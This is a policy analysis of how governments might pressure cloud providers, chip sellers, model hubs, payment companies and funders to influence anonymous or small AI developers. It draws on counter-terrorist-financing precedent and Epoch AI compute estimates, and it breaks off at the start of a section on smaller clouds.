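# Holding enablers at risk: pressure on the cloud providers, chip sellers, model hubs, payment companies and funders of diffuse AI developers

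## What enablers are and why pressure falls on them

Holding enablers at risk is a strategy of coercion in which a government threatens the suppliers of someone it cannot easily threaten directly. To hold something at risk is to credibly threaten it so that whoever values it changes course. Since 2001 governments have used this strategy mainly against terrorist groups, by penalising the banks, charities and donors that moved the groups' money. In artificial intelligence, governments would put pressure on cloud providers, chip sellers, websites that host models, payment companies and funders, in the hope of influencing the small or anonymous developers who depend on them. An enabler here is a company or person that supplies something a developer needs without directing the developer's work.

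### What a small project needs

Chroma, an image generator released in 2025, is a convenient example because its developer, who goes by Lodestone Rock, publicly thanks or links to most of the project's suppliers. The project is lawful and serves only as an illustration.

According to lodestones' *Chroma1-Base*, Lodestone Rock built Chroma by taking FLUX.1-schnell, a model from the German company Black Forest Labs, cutting it from 12 billion parameters to 8.9 billion, and training it on 5 million samples picked from a pool of 20 million. FLUX.1-schnell is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and run it. The weights are the numbers that encode what a model has learned, as Sharma (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*. Further training of an existing model is called fine-tuning, and it usually costs far less than training a new one. The term fits Chroma loosely, since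 Lodestone Rock calls the work pretraining and the cost was closer to that of training a new model.

Most of that bill was for compute, the computing power used to train and run models. An early progress report, lodestones' *Chroma*, gave a figure of more than 6,000 hours on the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that analysts also use as a unit for other chips' capacity ("H100-equivalents"). The final total was about 105,000 hours, according to the copy of the release note in Diffus' *Chroma* (2025). At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $210,000. Replacing one oversized layer of the network, however, took a day on a single RTX 3090, a gaming card.

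| Input | Where Chroma got it | Enablers who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | FLUX.1-schnell | Companies that publish weights; model hubs |
| Compute | About 105,000 H100 hours, supplier unnamed | Cloud providers; chip sellers |
| Hosting | Hugging Face, Civitai, GitHub | Model hubs; the web-infrastructure firms beneath them |
| A way to receive money | A Ko-fi donation page; Bitcoin and Ethereum addresses | Payment processors; card networks; crypto exchanges |
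| Funders | An anonymous donor; the company Fictional.ai | The funders themselves |

Hugging Face and Civitai are model hubs, websites where people publish and download models. A payment processor connects a merchant to the card networks through a bank.

The list looks much the same for Anthracite, a group whose members go by online handles and who fine-tune language models to imitate the prose of Anthropic's Claude. Hugging Face's *Anthracite Core* listed 28 team members. For its first model, Anthracite fine-tuned Qwen-2 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on eight AMD chips that a sponsor called Kearm paid for. Anthracite's *magnum v4 9b* says a later, smaller model used Google's Gemma 2 9B and eight Nvidia H100s from the company Recursal/Featherless. The group changed its base model, chipmaker and sponsor, and kept only its model hub, Hugging Face. This suggests that some inputs have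 many possible suppliers and others have few, but it doesn't show how fast a group could switch under threat, because nobody was pressing Anthracite to do so.

Lodestone Rock and Anthracite can be called diffuse developers, meaning AI developers with no single headquarters or legal body to threaten. The term covers anonymous individuals, volunteer groups and loose online projects.

### Why deterrence needs an address

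Deterrence changes what people do by changing what they expect to happen if they act. Trager and Zagorcheva (2006), in *Deterring Terrorism*, distinguish deterrence by punishment, where a state threatens to harm something the adversary values, from deterrence by denial, where it makes the act so hard that trying looks hopeless. Both require the adversary to understand the threat and weigh what it could lose against what it could gain. Punishment also requires that the state can reach something the adversary values more than the expected gain from acting, and that both its threat and its promise to hold back are believable. Punishing a group may require finding its members, a difficulty Trager and Zagorcheva call the "return address problem".

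They raise that problem only for punishment. Denial can work against people whose names nobody knows, as a locked door does. But denying someone a commercial service takes some identification. A cloud provider that wants to refuse Lodestone Rock has to tell it apart from other customers, or refuse everyone who looks similar.

A diffuse developer tends to fail these tests. Its members may be anonymous and live in several countries, and it may have no licence to revoke, no office to search and few assets to seize. Punishment may also come too late. Developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, so even a threat that sways the developer after release does nothing about the copies.

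The protection that diffuseness gives can be overstated. Scattered Spider, a loose community of mostly young hackers, looked for years like a group that nobody could deter. In Uren (2026), *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, the cybercrime expert Allison Nixon explains that the FBI will not arrest juveniles and that teenagers with no concept of the future are hard to steer. Yet several security firms had concluded that two to four people were running most of the operations, and in July 2026 a British court sentenced two leading members to five and a half years each. Diffuseness protected the group long enough for it to take part in over 100 intrusions, but not permanently. However, police had clear crimes and angry victims to work from, and they have nothing to investigate when a fine-tuner has broken no law.

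Suppliers are easier to pressure than diffuse developers because they have addresses, licences, bank accounts and shareholders, and they mostly don't care much about any one customer. Trager and Zagorcheva similarly expected parts of a terrorist network's support system to be less motivated than the fighters and so easier to influence with ordinary threats, especially early in the preparations for an attack.

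A small chance of a large penalty can outweigh a supplier's profit from a customer. Let *v* be the profit from serving the customer, *p* the chance that the customer is one the government wanted refused, and *L* the penalty if so. Serving the customer without asking questions makes sense only if *v* > *pL*. A fine-tune that occupies eight H100s for two days uses 384 chip-hours, worth $768 at the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. If the penalty is $1 million and the chance is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $1,000, which is more than the supplier would earn even if the whole $768 were profit.

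The supplier's next step depends on *c*, the cost of checking. If *c* is less than *v*, the supplier has reason to introduce know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who customers are, and sometimes what they want the service for, before it serves them. If *c* is more than *v*, it drops the whole class of customers, including lawful ones, because checking each costs more than the business is worth. Bankers call this de-risking. Small developers each bring in little money, so they look exposed to it.

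A company that a government can easily locate complies fast, and may well do more than the government asked. Khawam describes a related overreaction, although the firm was a developer and not an enabler. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

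The threat must also come with a promise to spare enablers that comply. Trager and Zagorcheva treat deterrence as a kind of bargain, in which the target must believe the state's promise of restraint as well as its threat of harm. A cloud provider that expects a fine whether or not it checks its customers has no reason to pay for the checks.

### Chokepoints, and where there are none

Deterring one supplier accomplishes little if another takes its place. Trager and Zagorcheva similarly argue that deterring particular individuals weakens a group only when few others would fill their roles, which is often true only to a limited degree in terrorist networks. This is why there is interest in chokepoints, stages of supply that so few firms control that pressure on those firms affects most users.

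*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes Hugging Face as approaching an "obligatory passage point", because it hosts the models, converts their files and supplies the default loading options in software that people run at home. Nvidia has since bought the company, as Stokel-Walker (2026) mentions in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, so the leading seller of AI chips now owns the best-known model hub. Large-scale compute may be another such point, since much of it is held by the hyperscalers Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest owners of data centres.

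Base models are a poor place to apply pressure, at least for Washington. Chinese models make up 41% of Hugging Face downloads, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026), and pressure on American publishers of weights would not reach those models.

Some uses of a model don't pass through a supplier. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that when customers run an open-weight model on their own machines, with no commercial service involved, there is no shared place from which anyone could monitor it. But running such models at scale still takes specialised chips, typically in centralised clusters that most people cannot afford, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) identifies access to those clusters as a concrete point of intervention. It adds that a true peer-to-peer network, with training spread over many owners' machines, might have no obvious point of accountability.

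### Deter, deny, reveal

Pressure on an enabler can deter the enabler, deny the developer an input, or reveal who the developer is. These effects are worth distinguishing because a measure can succeed at one and fail at another.

Deterring the enabler means only that the supplier changes its own conduct. For example, in 2025 the White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials wary of regulation blocked it, Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). One of Axios's sources thought a formal ban might be unnecessary because procurement rules, public pressure campaigns and threats to use the Entity List (foreign parties that American firms may not supply without a licence) could get companies to drop the models. Lawyers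 call it jawboning when officials informally press a private company to act against a third party.

Denial depends on what happens to the developer. If a hub gives in to pressure and deletes a model the same afternoon, but the developer has it up elsewhere by evening, the government has deterred the hub completely and denied the developer almost nothing. Substitutes exist for several inputs. Bulletproof hosts rent out servers and promise to ignore complaints and police requests. Stablecoins, cryptocurrency tokens whose issuers keep the price tied to a currency such as the dollar, can replace card payments. Denial therefore requires leverage, meaning the share of a needed input that the developer still lacks after finding what substitutes it can.

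People who write about open-weight models disagree over how much a ban can restrict access to them. The reporter Tony Peng argues that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people still need a hub to download from or a cloud to run on, and that a US ban can reach both. MacCarthy thinks driving a dangerous model underground would deter ordinary companies and users, but concedes that facilities outside US jurisdiction are the real enforcement problem. Peng and MacCarthy could both be right, because a ban could greatly shrink a model's audience and still not stop a determined person with a copy and enough chips.

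Revealing is the least dramatic effect but may be the most useful, because identifying and locating a diffuse developer can bring it within reach of ordinary law. Export controls already work partly this way. A US licensing rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires recipients of certain chips in China to use know-your-customer (KYC) procedures that keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the Commerce Department went further in November and required overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries to identify their end users. Revealing can also conflict with denying, because a provider that cuts off a suspicious customer can no longer see what that customer is doing.

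### What governments have done so far

No government appears to have adopted pressure on enablers as a policy against diffuse AI developers. The American measures above target countries and named companies. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for Chinese AI firms, Uren reported. (Designation is the formal listing of a person or firm; under sanctions, it freezes the target's assets and bars others from dealing with it.) *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese maker of open-weight models on the Entity List over the copying of American models. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House's voluntary review scheme for new models explicitly exempts open models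 once they are released.

The nearest thing to a precedent is a letter of August 22 about one harmful product. In it, the State Attorneys General (2025), 47 of them counting US territories, asked Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple how they cut off sellers of tools for making sexual deepfakes of people without consent. They wanted the companies to search for such sellers instead of waiting for complaints. They named no penalty and made a point of saying they respected the companies' First Amendment rights. Though only a request, the letter followed the same strategy, because officials with little power over scattered sellers wrote to the firms that process the sellers' payments.

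Most of the evidence on whether such pressure works therefore comes from other fields, chiefly terrorist financing, extremist websites, criminal hosting firms and adult content, and it applies unevenly to AI. Results from website shutdowns probably overstate how well removing a model after release would work, because a website needs its host every day, while a model needs one mainly until enough people have copies. Hugging Face counted 43,404 downloads of Chroma1-Base in a single month. The same results probably understate the effect of withholding compute. An extremist forum can run on almost any server, but a training run the size of Chroma's needs scarce chips for a long stretch, and a supplier who acts during that stretch can prevent the model from being made.

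## How counter-terrorist financing pressures facilitators

The campaign against terrorist financing is the largest attempt so far to influence an elusive opponent through its suppliers. Governments run it mostly through banks, because most of what a terrorist group buys involves moving money at some point and banks already record who moves it. The people and firms who help a group raise or move money, whom officials call facilitators, correspond to the enablers of an AI developer. In 1995 the United States began sanctioning terrorists as well as the governments that sponsored them, according to OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions. But most of the present system dates from the weeks after September 11, 2001.

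### How a name on a list becomes a frozen account

President George W. Bush signed *Executive Order 13224* (2001) twelve days after the September 11 attacks. It freezes, or "blocks", all property that listed people have in the United States or that comes into the hands of a US person, a term that includes the foreign branches of American companies. US persons may not deal in that property or give listed people money, goods or services. A bank therefore has to check its customers, and the parties to their payments, against the government's list and freeze the money if it finds a match. Listed people get no warning, because Bush reasoned that they would move the funds at once.

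The order lets the government list facilitators as well as attackers. The State Department can list foreigners who commit attacks or pose a significant risk of doing so. The Treasury can list people who give them "financial, material, or technological support", and the 2001 text also let it list people "otherwise associated with" them. Support for a listed supporter counts too, so once the Treasury has listed a donor, it can list a bank that keeps serving the donor. President Donald Trump's revision, *Executive Order 13886* (2019), removed the "otherwise associated with" wording and added the leaders of listed groups and people who had trained with those groups.

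A listing under the 2001 order restricts access to goods as well as money. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, requires exporters, American or foreign, to get a licence before sending a listed person anything covered by US export rules, including advanced AI chips.

The State Department keeps a separate list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations. Under the U.S. Code section *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*, anyone who knowingly gives a listed group material support faces up to 20 years in prison, or up to life if someone dies as a result. Congress raised the maximum from 10 years to 15 in 2001 and to 20 in 2015. The supporter must know that the group is on the list or that it engages in terrorism, but needn't want an attack to happen. Congress reasoned in 1996 that these groups are so tainted by crime that any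 contribution helps them commit crimes.

The same section also requires a bank that becomes aware it holds a listed group's money to keep the money and report it to the Treasury. The bank cannot legally just close the account and send the customer elsewhere. If it knowingly fails to keep or report the money, the civil penalty is $50,000 per violation or twice the sum involved, whichever is greater. The system therefore helps investigators identify people as well as cutting off their money, because each report provides a name and a trail to follow.

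If only American law applied, a group could bank in another country. On September 28, 2001, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373* required every member state to make financing terrorism a crime, to freeze the assets of people who commit or facilitate it "without delay", and to stop anyone on its territory from providing them with financial services. Governments had 90 days to report what they had done. The resolution contains no names and leaves each government to draw up its own list. The UN's own list grew out of an earlier resolution, 1267 of 1999, which first covered the Taliban. The Council soon extended it to al-Qaeda.

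Access to the dollar gives foreign banks a stronger motive than a UN resolution does. A bank outside the United States usually makes dollar payments through a correspondent account, which it holds at an American bank. Under Executive Order 13886, the Treasury can close or restrict the correspondent accounts of any foreign bank that has knowingly handled a significant transaction for someone on the list. The terrorism order had never carried such a sanction before, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Terrorism Sanctions Go Secondary* (2019). American prosecutors may have no case against a regional bank in a country where the payment is legal, but the bank's importers and exporters need dollars, and losing their business would cost it far more than one suspicious customer brings in.

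The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts similar pressure on whole countries. The G7 governments founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it took on terrorist financing in October 2001. Its standards, the 40 Recommendations, call on governments to make banks identify their customers, report suspicious transactions and freeze the assets of listed people. Assessors from other countries check whether a government has these laws and whether they work. FATF places countries with serious gaps on a "grey list" for closer monitoring. It places the worst, which have long included Iran and North Korea, on a "black list" and asks its members to take countermeasures against them. FATF cannot fine anyone, but banks abroad treat a listed country's banks as risky, ask them more questions and sometimes cut ties. That threat gives governments a reason to discipline their own banks.

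The government supplies the names and threatens penalties, but the bank does most of the searching, so the government doesn't need to know where a listed person is. The bank also pays for the staff and software, and decides what to do when a customer's name almost matches one on the list.

### Why financiers should be easier to deter than attackers

Deterrence theorists became interested in facilitators because the attackers themselves looked impossible to deter. Davis and Jenkins (2002), in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a RAND study for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, began by asking what al-Qaeda's members hold dear and how the United States could threaten it. They decided that deterrence alone was "too limiting and too naive" and recommended a wider range of influence, from inducements to military force. They saw al-Qaeda as a system of leaders, lieutenants, recruiters,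 foot soldiers, financiers and sympathetic preachers, all with different things to lose, and so thought it a mistake to ask whether the United States could deter the organization as a whole. Even if Osama bin Laden felt he had nothing to lose, at least some of his financiers lived in comfort and had families and reputations.

Later writers mostly agree. Fisher (2007), in *Deterrence, Terrorism, American Values*, thinks suicide bombers probably can't be deterred, but notes that others in the network may weigh costs more clearly, own assets that are easier to target, or care less. Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*, suggests that financiers are probably the least fanatical people in the system and have the most to lose. Wilner adds that al-Qaeda spent about $30 million a year before 2001, by the 9/11 Commission's estimate, partly on salaries, so cutting its funding also hits people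 who work for pay.

A state that threatens financiers still has to find some of them. Trager and Zagorcheva concede that states often struggle to do this in advance, and propose concentrating investigators on the money trail after a large attack. A government known for doing so may deter future donors. Punishing a financier can therefore be worthwhile even when the diplomatic damage outweighs the benefit of stopping that one person, because it can also deter other financiers. The same reasoning would apply to fining a cloud provider, since its competitors would learn of the fine.

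They also recommend threatening people early in a plot. In their account, a supporter holds back when the expected punishment exceeds the benefit of a successful attack multiplied by its chance of success, and that chance is lowest at the start. Suppose a donor values a successful attack at 100 units. If the plot has a 10% chance of success when the donor first considers paying for it, an expected punishment of 11 units is enough to deter the donor. Once the chance has risen to 80%, the expected punishment must exceed 80 units.

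Pressure through a bank differs from what this literature calls indirect deterrence, which relies on a sponsor's influence over the group it supports. In an example from Sin (2024), *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, Washington tells Iran that it will hold Iran responsible for any Hezbollah attack on American interests, and expects Iran to restrain Hezbollah. Banks have no such influence over what their customers plan. They can only stop serving them, so the effect on the customer is mainly denial. Deterrence by delegitimization doesn't involve suppliers at all. It means discrediting a group's violence among the people whose approval the group needs, an idea Sin credits to a 2011 article by Wilner.

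A bank that drops a terrorist customer and keeps proper records can reasonably expect to be left in peace, because nobody wants to eradicate banks. A standard objection to deterring terrorists therefore applies much less to banks. Davis and Jenkins point out that the United States wants to eradicate al-Qaeda and that al-Qaeda knows it, which leaves little room for a bargain that offers safety in return for restraint. *Fencing in Warfare* answers that a government can fight a group while aiming its threats at the many people around it.

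The evidence for tailoring threats to supporters is much weaker than the reasoning. START's *Threatening what the terrorists and their supporters hold dear* (2012) reviewed the research and gave it a score of 1 for empirical support because it consisted of anecdotes. The examples were that some radical clerics in Britain toned down their sermons after a 2006 law against glorifying terrorism, and that Iran reduced its support for terrorism in the 1990s for fear of American pressure. Neither concerns a bank or a private donor. Davis and Jenkins had already warned that getting action from the states where targets lived was harder than identifying the targets.

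### Why banks drop lawful customers

Bankers are easier to predict than clerics because they can calculate whether a customer is worth the risk. For a bank, as for the cloud provider, serving a customer unchecked makes sense only if *v* > *pL*. Suppose a customer brings in a profit of *v* = $2,000 a year and has a *p* = 1% chance of bringing the bank a penalty of *L* = $1 million. The expected penalty is $10,000, five times the profit, so the bank drops the customer. The account would be worth keeping only if the chance of a penalty were below 0.2%, or one in 500.

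The bank's decision depends heavily on the size of *L*. If the bank feared only the $50,000 minimum penalty for failing to hold a listed group's money, the expected cost at 1% would be $500, and it could keep the customer. Sanctions penalties can be far larger. BNP Paribas, a French bank, paid almost $9 billion in 2014 for moving money for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, although that case involved deliberate concealment, not an honest mistake. Losing access to the dollar may be worse still. If a bank values that access at $1 billion, it should drop the $2,000 customer when the chance of losing access is above two in a million, and no background check can rule out a risk that small. The words "knowingly" and "significant" in the 2019 order should reassure the bank, but it has to guess how the Treasury will interpret them.

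Where the penalty is smaller, a check can make the account worth keeping. If the check costs *c* and leaves a chance *p′* of a penalty, the customer is worth keeping if *v* > *c* + *p′L*. Suppose a $500 check reduces the chance in the first example from 1% to 0.1%. The bank spends $500 on the check and bears $1,000 in remaining risk, so it still makes $500. If the check costs $1,500, the bank loses $500 and closes the account. A customer worth $50,000 a year could stay with no check at all, so being profitable protects customers about as well as being honest does.

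The same arithmetic explains de-risking. Among 100 customers like the one in the example, the bank expects one to trigger the penalty. Dropping all 100 costs the bank $200,000 in profit and avoids an expected loss of $1 million. The bank's calculation leaves out the losses of the other 99 customers, who also lose their accounts.

Charities in war zones and small money-transfer firms fit this pattern, since they send modest sums to places that worry compliance officers. Sue Eckert, Kay Guinane and Andrea Hall surveyed American nonprofits that work abroad for *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017), and two-thirds reported trouble with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common complaint, at 37%, while only about 6% had lost an account. About 42% said they had resorted to carrying cash, the form of money that authorities find hardest to trace.

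Remittance firms fared worse. In a 2015 World Bank survey, 28% of the money-transfer companies that answered, and 45% of their agents, said they could no longer get bank accounts. The survey measured lost accounts, not whether less money reached families, and some firms kept operating through other banks or by moving cash. Counter-terrorism rules are not the only cause of either result, because money-laundering rules and thin profits also lead banks to close accounts, and banks rarely explain why they do. The Charity & Security Network warned that the 2019 order's threat to correspondent accounts could restrict nonprofits further. The inequality suggests the same, because the order raised *L* for every foreign bank on the route.

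### How much the target actually loses

A closed account shows that the government has influenced the bank. The effect on the customer depends on leverage. A rough formula for it, which is a simplification made up for this purpose and comes from none of the deterrence literature, is:

input lost = controllable share × compliance rate × (1 − share replaced)

The controllable share is the fraction of the input that comes from suppliers the government can reach. The compliance rate is the fraction of that supply that those suppliers cut off, and the share replaced is the fraction of the lost supply that the target gets from other sources.

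Suppose a group gets 70% of its money through banks that a government can pressure, the banks stop 90% of that, and the group replaces 20% of what it loses. Its shortfall is then 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.504, or about half its money. If it can replace 95% of what it loses, the shortfall is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0315, or about 3%. A government that counted closed accounts would report the same success in both cases, because the banks did the same thing. Even if the government could pressure every supplier and all of them complied fully, a target that can replace 95% of its losses would go without only 5%.

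The formula leaves out time and price. A group that needs six months to find a new route for its money may eventually replace most of it, giving it a high replacement share, but the money may come too late for its plans, and a smuggler may have taken a large cut. Losing half an input also doesn't always mean losing half the output. A group with half its payroll may carry on at a smaller scale, whereas a training run may fail if half the chips disappear and the rest don't have enough memory to hold the model.

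### Whether cutting off the money has worked

In *The Fight against Terrorist Financing* (2006), Clunan cites a well-informed former participant in the campaign against terrorist financing who considered it "the most successful part" of counterterrorism since 2001. Helfstein (2012), in *The Next Decade of Countering Threat Finance*, judged it valuable for hindering terrorist activity but noted that domestic plots linked to Islamic extremism were still increasing. Praise from a participant is weak evidence, but better evidence is hard to get because, as Wilner explains, a successful threat leaves nothing to observe, and it is hard to show why an attack didn't happen.

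Peter Neumann, a terrorism scholar at King's College London, argued against the campaign on terrorist financing in *Don't Follow the Money* (2017). In 2015 the Islamic State had a budget of up to $1.7 billion, much of it from oil, taxes and extortion in territory it controlled. All the terrorist assets frozen worldwide that year came to less than $60 million. Attackers in Europe were using trucks and knives, which they paid for with wages, loans or petty crime. Neumann concluded that the policy targeted terrorists who moved large sums through international banks, which most no longer needed to do.

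Katherine Bauer and Matthew Levitt, both former Treasury officials, replied in *Foreign Affairs* later that year. They accepted that funding had become more local and that many attackers financed themselves, but thought governments should adapt their financial tools rather than abandon them. A group that taxes a city still wants to buy things abroad, so keeping the city's banks out of the international financial system limits what the group can buy with its income. Payments too small to stop can still help investigators identify an attacker's associates.

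Neumann is right about cheap attacks. When someone rents a van with their own wages, the controllable share is close to zero, because no bank can distinguish that rental from the thousands of others it processes. The same is true of taxes collected at gunpoint. The share was probably much higher for al-Qaeda before 2001, when it had foreign donors and a payroll. The comparison between $1.7 billion and $60 million is less persuasive than it looks, because a donor who is scared into keeping the money leaves nothing to freeze. Bauer and Levitt's best argument is more about identifying people than denying them money, and it holds even if the frozen sums are trivial.

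### How far AI developers resemble terrorist groups

AI developers resemble terrorist networks in some of the ways that make facilitators an attractive target. Davis and Jenkins found that al-Qaeda had no single "center of gravity" whose loss would bring it down, and the same is true of people who fine-tune models under online handles. These developers' suppliers have more to lose than the developers do, and earn little from any one of them. Cheap fine-tunes also pose the same problem as cheap attacks. An individual can pay a few hundred dollars for one out of wages, so pressure on funders or banks would barely affect it. A project as expensive as Chroma is more likely to need a sponsor, who could be threatened.

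The largest difference from terrorist financing is that most AI developers act lawfully. Executive Order 13224 defines terrorism as a violent or dangerous act that appears intended to intimidate civilians or to sway a government, and training or publishing a model does not meet that definition. The Treasury could list a developer who gave technological support to a listed group, but that would cover very few people. To go further, a government would have to define which models or conduct it forbids. Until it does, a bank or a cloud provider has no list to check customers against and no reason to expect a penalty unless officials hint at one. A hint may be worse for small developers than a rule, because a company that cannot estimate its risk has a reason to drop all of them. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, says that even the existing system, which targets violence, has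 constitutional flaws.

Charities are therefore a better guide than al-Qaeda to how small AI developers would fare. Like charities, these developers are mostly lawful, bring their suppliers little revenue, and are hard for a nervous compliance department to tell apart from the few dangerous customers. If cloud providers and payment companies behaved as banks did, a typical hobbyist would face delays and extra paperwork more often than outright refusal, and some hobbyists would move to suppliers who ask fewer questions.

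Most AI developers are also much less committed than terrorists. Someone who releases models for fun, reputation or a modest income is unlikely to risk prison, so ordinary threats could work on a developer the government can identify. Revealing a developer's identity is therefore more valuable, relative to denying them resources, than it is in counterterrorism, where the person identified may be willing to die.

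International agreement on AI is also weaker. Resolution 1373 bound every UN member within weeks of the September 11 attacks, which almost all of them condemned. Governments have no comparable agreement about which AI models are unacceptable, and China, whose companies publish many of the most popular open-weight models, has little reason to join an American one. The controllable share is therefore lower for anything a developer can get from abroad.

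Compute may be a better point of pressure than money. A group that loses a bank account can turn to cash, gold, informal money transfers or local extortion, and money intended for an attack looks the same as any other money. A developer who loses access to several hundred H100s needs to find several hundred more. A provider renting out chips can see how many a customer is using and for how long, although that doesn't tell it what the customer is training.

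## How much AI compute a few providers control

Compute looks like a chokepoint because five American companies own most of it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total, equivalent to roughly 5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

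That estimate is nearly a year old, and the stock has grown quickly since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, a stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would reach around 50 million by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether the hyperscalers' share has risen or fallen. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's custom chips in one quarter of 2026, which favours Google. But Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its data-centre growth in the quarter ending January 2026.

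### How Epoch AI counts the chips

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices to get a number of chips, and then splits the chips among buyers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners starts the split from Nvidia's statements that its largest four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and uses analysts' estimates to divide up that half. For example, the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) in 2024, compared with 224,000 for Meta and 125,000 for Oracle.

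Epoch AI used Meta's capital spending to check its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Analysts had put that share at about 11% in 2024. If it had stayed there in 2025, Nvidia would have received a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than in 2024, even though Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised the share to about 13%.

It also adjusts for discounts. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less per chip than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. With *h* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, that is 0.95 / 0.9, or about 6% more chips than their share of revenue implies. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, all of which Epoch AI credits to the designer.

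Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts different chips into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, by dividing each chip's rated speed on 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Rated speed can differ from speed in use, so two fleets with the same H100-equivalent total can do different amounts of work.

The count has gaps, and some of them matter more for small developers than for large ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales leaves out gaming cards, such as the one Lodestone Rock used to replace a layer of Chroma. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips only from 2022, Google's from 2023 and other designers' from 2024, and it doesn't subtract retired chips. Older chips are a small part of the total because sales have grown so fast, but developers can still fine-tune models on them. Smuggling adds more uncertainty, since Epoch AI thinks that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland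 China illegally in 2024 and 2025.

The least certain part of the estimate is "Other", the category for owners Epoch AI doesn't track individually. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the organization found it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from this category, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. Taking 1 million off a total of 21 million raises the hyperscalers' share from about 68% to 71%, which probably explains why Epoch AI had earlier put the share at about two-thirds. This one correction therefore seems to have moved the figure by three points, compared with eight points of estimated growth over almost two years, so the 71% is good evidence that hyperscalers hold most AI compute, but not of their exact share.

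### Owning chips, renting them out and using them

The 71% is a share of ownership. For pressure on suppliers, who rents chips out matters more, and shares of the rental market can differ a lot from shares of ownership.

Google owns far more AI compute than outside customers can rent from it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that about 3.4 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips were running at the end of 2025. Half of them served Google Cloud, and roughly 35% of that half ran Google DeepMind's models. That leaves about 1.1 million (3.4 million × 0.5 × 0.65) for everything else Google Cloud sells. Google owned a quarter of the world's AI compute, but outside customers could probably rent closer to 7% of what was running worldwide, and Anthropic was already using some of that.

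Meta owned about a tenth of the world total but had no cloud business, so a government that threatened it would not have cut off any small developer's rented chips. Microsoft, by contrast, rents chips from smaller clouds and rents them out again to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. SpaceX also supplies chips to other companies, though it is not one of the five hyperscalers. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, and Google, which is a hyperscaler, has signed a deal for 110,000 of SpaceX's chips from October. Epoch AI doesn't estimate each company's share of the chips that outsiders can rent, the figure an official planning to pressure cloud providers would most want.

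Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that the five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Updated estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put compute use at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceX's (formerly xAI).

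These add up to about 6.1 million. If chips take one quarter to install after they are sold, about 16 million were running at the time, and the five laboratories used 38% of them. If installation takes two quarters, only about 12 million were running and the laboratories used 51%, although a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta. The five laboratories probably used less than half of the running chips, but they could have used more.

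Only part of the rest is available to hobbyists. Google and Meta use large parts of it to choose advertisements and posts for their users, and some of it runs open-weight models or trains systems for biology and robotics. The frontier laboratories are also taking more. In Epoch AI's illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic hold 20% of the world's compute and their compute grows a third faster than the world's each year, they reach about 40% in two and a half years and 80% in five. Their buying is the most likely cause of the roughly 30% rise in rental prices by May 2026. So far, small developers are more likely to have paid higher prices because of this concentration than to have been refused service.

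### The smaller clouds

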